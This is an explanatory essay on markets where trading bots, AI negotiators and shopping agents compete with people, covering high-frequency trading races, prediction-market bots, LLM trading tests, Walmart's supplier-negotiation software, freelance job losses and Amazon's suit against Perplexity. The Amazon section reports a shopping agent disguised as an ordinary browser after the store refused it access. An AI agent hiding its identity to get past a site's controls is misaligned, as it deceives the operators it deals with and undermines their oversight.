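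Suppose ten equally good designers each send a client one proposal, and the client picks one at random. Each designer has a 10% chance. If one of them uses agents to send 31 proposals, the client receives 40, and each of the other nine designers has only a 2.5% chance. If all ten send 31, each is back at 10%, but the client receives 310 proposals. As in the contest model, the designers have paid for agents that leave their chances unchanged. The client might then use an AI to sort the proposals, which would expose designers who write without AI to biased selection. A limit of one proposal per designer would prevent this, if the platform could enforce it.

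## Field data: markets where software and people already compete

Financial exchanges, supplier contracts, freelance platforms and online shops provide records of people and software competing for real money, often for years. Most of this software does one narrow job, so its results are a good guide to how general-purpose agents would perform only where both would win or lose for the same reason.

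### Races that last a few millionths of a second

In the 1990s, people on trading floors still handled most financial trades. Software now handles nearly all of them, and some of its profit comes from speed alone. Suppose a trading firm has a standing offer on the London Stock Exchange to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 each. The price of a closely related asset then jumps in Chicago, which makes the shares worth £10.02. A race begins:

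1. The firm's software sees the jump and sends a message to cancel the offer.
2. Its rivals' software sees the same jump and sends orders to buy at £10.00.
3. The exchange puts the messages in a queue and processes them one at a time.
4. If a rival's order comes first, the rival gains £20 at the firm's expense. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades.
5. The exchange tells the losers that their messages failed.

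Ordinary market data leave out failed messages, so researchers could not see who had lost a race or whether one had taken place. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used a British regulator's legal powers to obtain all 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race whenever at least two traders went for the same offer at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

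The shares of each of the hundred largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute, and races accounted for 22% of the trading in them. The winner typically beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. Their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages have to be to count as a race.

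Six firms won 82% of the races but had posted only 42% of the offers that racers took, which means that much of their profit came from slower traders. Traders who expect to lose some races protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which investors pay for. The races cost 0.0053% of the value of all other trading. The usual gap costs investors just over 0.03%, so eliminating the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. Someone who buys £10,000 of shares would save about 53 pence, so the saving matters more to a pension fund than to a household.

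The proposed remedy is for the exchange to collect orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price. A trader who is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would then benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before a batch closed, which would happen one time in 10,000. Otherwise the rivals' orders would all reach the same batch, where the best price wins. The firms that profit from the races have good reason to oppose this change.

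Most human traders left the trading floor or now work through software. Investors still gained overall because electronic trading greatly reduced costs, especially in its early years. A language model that takes seconds to answer cannot compete at this speed, but slower markets can also reward speed, as the simulated restaurant market did.

### Who wins in prediction markets

On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract that a candidate will win an election costs 60 cents, the price implies a chance of about 60%. Every contract eventually pays out or expires worthless, so researchers can calculate exactly who gained.

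It is harder to tell which traders are software, because Polymarket publishes every account's trades but not who or what controls the account. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino, Bloomberg, April 2026) classed an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active or made 1,000 trades in all. By this definition, a person who trades very often could count as a bot.

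Kalshi does not publish results for individual accounts. *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, compares traders who post offers, called makers, with those who accept them, called takers. Ordinary users are mostly takers, though professionals sometimes take offers too. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymous records from Kalshi for the month before the 2024 American election and groups traders by how often they had traded.

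| Study | Market and period | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverman and colleagues | Polymarket, from January 2025 | Accounts classed as bots | Gained $131 million |
| Silverman and colleagues | Polymarket, from January 2025 | All other accounts | Lost $131 million |
| Roosevelt Institute | Kalshi, July 2021 to May 2026 | Takers | Lost $583.5 million |
| Crane and Strumpf | Kalshi election markets, late 2024 | Traders who made one trade | Lost 55.9% |
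| Crane and Strumpf | Kalshi election markets, late 2024 | Traders who made over 5,000 trades | Gained 1.5% |

The Kalshi takers' loss was about 1.8% of the $32 billion traded, and roughly 64% of it came from sports.

The large loss among people who traded once before the election is weak evidence of poor skill, because they may just have been unlucky in a single election. They put 73% of their money in the main contract on Kamala Harris, who lost. Suppose her contracts cost 45 cents and Donald Trump's cost 55 cents. A group that put 73% of its money on Harris and 27% on Trump would lose about 51% if Trump won, but would gain about 62% if Harris won.

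The Polymarket results cover thousands of events, so luck matters less. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a summary of research by Joshua Della Vedova, bots made $133 million without predicting better than ordinary traders. The bots picked the right outcome 49.9% of the time, while ordinary traders were right 51.3% of the time and lost money.

The bots' advantage came from the prices they paid. A contract's average profit is the chance of being right minus its price. A trader who is right 51.3% of the time but pays an average of 53 cents loses 1.7 cents a contract, while one who is right 49.9% of the time and pays 48 cents gains 1.9 cents. On average, bots bought more than eight days before the outcome, and casual traders bought about three days before, when prices had already moved towards the right answer. Della Vedova attributes about 70% of the bots' advantage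 to this timing.

A person could copy part of this strategy by trading early and posting offers instead of accepting them. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found that successful traders did post offers in the 588 million Polymarket trades they studied (*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*). But if news breaks while a person is asleep, a faster trader may take their offer before they can withdraw it, as in the share market.

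Some software makes money without predicting anything. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 48 cents and one that pays $1 when it doesn't costs 49 cents, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and receive $1 whatever happens. These opportunities disappear as soon as someone takes them. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) reports that the most successful account on Polymarket made about $2.0 million from price inconsistencies of this general type, and that some of the largest players traded like bots.

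Most of the bots in the Bloomberg analysis lost money, however, and most of the bots' gains went to 823 accounts that made over $100,000 each. Profits were also concentrated among traders in general. In November 2026, 1% of Polymarket accounts took 91% of the profits from bets on the American midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

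Despite these losses, monthly trading on the two platforms grew from $1.8 billion in April 2025 to $24.2 billion a year later. Many people may have lost money, left and been replaced by newcomers, which the totals would not show. Almost half of the two million Polymarket accounts in the Bloomberg analysis had won or lost less than $10, which suggests that many people were only trying out the platform.

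### General-purpose agents as traders

The success of bots in these markets is not evidence that a general-purpose agent would make money for its owner. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. After 57 days, each had lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where they traded for only about the last month of the test, they lost an average of 1.1%. They may have done better there because they could search the whole market and avoid bets they knew little about, while on Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list.

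The agents made a decision every 15 to 45 minutes and placed orders that the exchange filled immediately, so they were takers, who as a group lose money on Kalshi. More research did not lead to better results, which fits Della Vedova's finding that the price of a trade matters more than the forecast.

General-purpose agents have not shown much skill in other markets either. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six on the stock market in three periods, hiding company names and dates so that the models could not rely on memory of what had happened. Some earned more than a fund that tracks large American companies, but a simple rule of following price trends beat them all. The agents sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash and bought back late. They earned as much without news headlines as with them.

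*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers agents that ordinary users set up themselves. In one group, 3,505 agents traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days. A later group traded mostly with pretend money. Neither group could predict which way prices would move, and the later group lost money and did worse than a benchmark for ordinary traders.

Several of these agents ran on models that are now old, and newer ones may trade better. General-purpose AI can also help indirectly, by writing the specialised software. The Roosevelt Institute cites a trading firm that spent more than $200,000 a year on data and "AI coding agents and servers." If coding agents make such software cheap, more people could own it, but they would then compete for the same mispriced contracts.

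### One buyer's software and many suppliers

Suppose the importer sells $20,000 of lamps a year to a large retailer. A buyer at the retailer could probably negotiate a 1.5% discount, worth $300, but the negotiation would cost $400 in staff time, so nobody asks. If software can negotiate for $10, the retailer asks every supplier of this size, and the importer is no longer protected by being too small to be worth negotiating with.

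Walmart began to negotiate this way in Canada in January 2021, using software from a company called Pactum. DeWitt (2022), a Walmart manager who had revived the project after the pandemic delayed it, wrote about the pilot with other authors in the *Harvard Business Review*. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) gives the main results from that article:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
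| Suppliers invited | 100 |
| Share that reached an agreement | 64%, against a target of 20% |
| Average time to reach an agreement | 11 days |
| Average saving on the spending negotiated | 1.5% |
| Average time to pay suppliers under the new terms | 35 days |

Later payment is also worth money to the buyer. If the retailer pays the importer after 35 days instead of 10, and the importer borrows at 8% a year, the delay costs the importer about $110 a year on top of the $300 discount. A supplier can still benefit from an agreement if it gets something in return, such as a longer contract.

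The pilot had no comparison group of people negotiating with similar suppliers, so it shows that software can win discounts, but not that it negotiates better than a person would.

The sellers of the software report larger effects. In Fortune (2021), Pactum reported a gain of 2.8% to 6.8% per supplier deal, which may include better terms as well as lower prices. Pactum now advertises more than 50 large customers, which handle a total of $55 billion of spending through its software. It also advertises more than 2,500 negotiations for the manufacturer Honeywell, with payment terms 10% better. All of these figures come from Pactum itself, which chose them to attract customers.

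The scale is possible because one program can hold 2,000 negotiations at once, according to Human Progress' *Contract Negotiation Bots Could Soon Be on Both Sides of the Table*. The buyer's software can learn from a thousand suppliers how large a discount firms of a given size will accept and use this against the next supplier, while each supplier has only its own negotiation to learn from.

Firms differ in how far they trust the software. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from a logistics research centre, reports that Walmart lets the software agree terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, an expert approves the final agreement. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were running AI negotiators at scale by July 2026.

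Large buyers gained from these negotiations, and suppliers that gave a discount and got nothing in return lost. The 64% who agreed evidently chose to deal with the software rather than walk away, but a small supplier may have few other customers of Walmart's size. Winning large discounts may also hurt the buyer later. *Brave New Procurement Deals* reports experiments in which people played suppliers. A chatbot told to be competitive won larger discounts than a collaborative one, but the suppliers trusted it less and were less keen to deal with it again.

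Purchasing is probably the best guide of these markets to what general-purpose agents will do, because the advantage there comes mainly from negotiating cheaply in words. Newer agents could extend that advantage to contracts with more complicated terms, but they could also help suppliers. If the importer had an agent with data on what other suppliers had conceded, the retailer's software would lose much of its information advantage, although Walmart would still be the larger firm.

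### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do jobs that clients have paid freelancers for. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

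These percentages measure ability, so they do not show how many freelancers lost contracts. To replace a freelancer, a client also has to think of using an agent, explain the job and check the result. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, trying an agent costs $30, and checking its work takes $60 of the client's time. A client who tries the agent first, and hires the freelancer if it fails, spends on average $90 plus $600 times the chance of failure.

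| Agent's success rate | Average cost of trying the agent first | Cost of hiring the freelancer at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $675 | $600 |
| 15% | $600 | $600 |
| 21% | $564 | $600 |
| 41.3% | $442 | $600 |

With these invented costs, trying an agent becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 15%. The freelancer would lose no work if the rate rose from 2.5% to 10%, but could lose a fifth of it if the rate rose from 10% to 20%. A client who can't tell good work from bad would either keep hiring people or accept poor results without knowing it.

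To measure how AI has affected freelancers, researchers have to separate its effect from everything else that changes demand. They usually compare work that AI can do with work it cannot. Suppose the number of writing jobs on a platform falls by 30% after a new model appears, while jobs that need manual skills fall by 10%. If both kinds of work would otherwise have followed the same trend, AI accounts for the 20-percentage-point difference.

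*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) applies this method to the freelance platform Upwork. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, freelancers in the most affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Design work fell similarly after image generators came out. Because those tools came out at a different time from ChatGPT, a general slump is a less likely explanation for both declines. Having a good record did not protect freelancers from these declines.

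In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) measured job advertisements instead of freelancers' earnings. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to those for manual-intensive work. Freelancers can keep most of their income when advertisements fall, for example by relying on regular clients. Some clients may also have moved their work to employees who now used ChatGPT, in which case those employees gained some of the work that freelancers lost.

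Studies of ordinary employment disagree more. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, based on American payroll records. They compared workers within the same firm, so a firm's general difficulties cannot explain the gap. But exposed jobs may also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. For instance, firms may have hired too many young programmers during the pandemic.

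Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. In 11 exposed occupations, they found that chatbots had no significant effect on either. Workers who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. Losses among young Americans could coexist with little change for the average Dane, since a firm that stops hiring does not reduce the pay of its current staff.

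People in the Danish study had adopted the software themselves, which is different from competing with an agent that does the whole job. In all four studies, the chatbots answered questions or drafted text for someone who then finished the work. The studies therefore provide little evidence about agents that can complete two in five freelance projects. The simulated freelance platform included such agents, but no people took part.

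Software can also change what people earn even when it doesn't do their work. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes an Oxford study of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, but drivers' inflation-adjusted hourly earnings before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%.

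Uber said it did not recognise the figures. The fall in hourly earnings may have other causes, such as more drivers waiting for the same number of passengers. Uber's larger share of each fare is harder to explain that way. Its algorithm sets both the passenger's price and the driver's pay, but each sees only their own figure. In this respect, Uber is like a retailer whose software negotiates with thousands of suppliers, except that drivers usually can't negotiate.

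### Whether a shop may keep customers' agents out

A shopper's agent can compare prices only if shops give it access. The first major legal test of this access concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in assistant can search Amazon and place orders for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

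Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a federal law against unauthorised access to computers and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off the site during the case. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on August 4. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to rule on how the federal law applies to AI agents.

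Amazon and Perplexity disputed who accesses Amazon's computers when a customer shops through Perplexity's assistant. Amazon argued that Perplexity does, using software disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. The court reasoned that because the assistant acts only on its user's instructions, "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers." This reasoning may be harder to apply to an agent that runs for days and decides for itself which shops to visit.

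In September the court refused to rehear the appeal, and the underlying case continues. The August decision found only that Amazon was unlikely to win under those two laws. It does not require shops to help agents or give up their technical defences. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who wrote about the ruling for retailers, call it an early and influential guide to shops' remaining legal options.

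The same disguise makes it hard to measure how much people buy through agents. If an agent looks like an ordinary browser, the shop records its purchases as the customer's own, so a count of purchases by agents that identify themselves will be too low. A count of visitors who arrive from an AI chatbot includes many people who choose and pay for the goods themselves.

Amazon could lose advertising revenue when people shop through agents. A person who searches the store sees paid listings among the results, while an agent may return a short list without them. If Amazon earns an average of $2 per order from paid listings, it loses that money whenever an agent ignores them. It could then raise its fees to sellers, who might pass the cost on to everyone, as in the simulated car rental market when assistants avoided optional charges. The shopper, meanwhile, can't see which products the agent rejected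 or whether a seller paid for its place on the list.

Agents could be most useful where prices differ in ways a single shopper cannot see. In 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers shop for the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one shop in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the customer. Instacart said its price tests were limited and random and used no personal data. It ended them within two weeks after the findings were published.

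It took hundreds of volunteers to uncover a 20% difference in the price of eggs. A company whose agents shopped for thousands of people could notice such a difference in a day if the store allowed the agents, but the company would still have to tell its customers.
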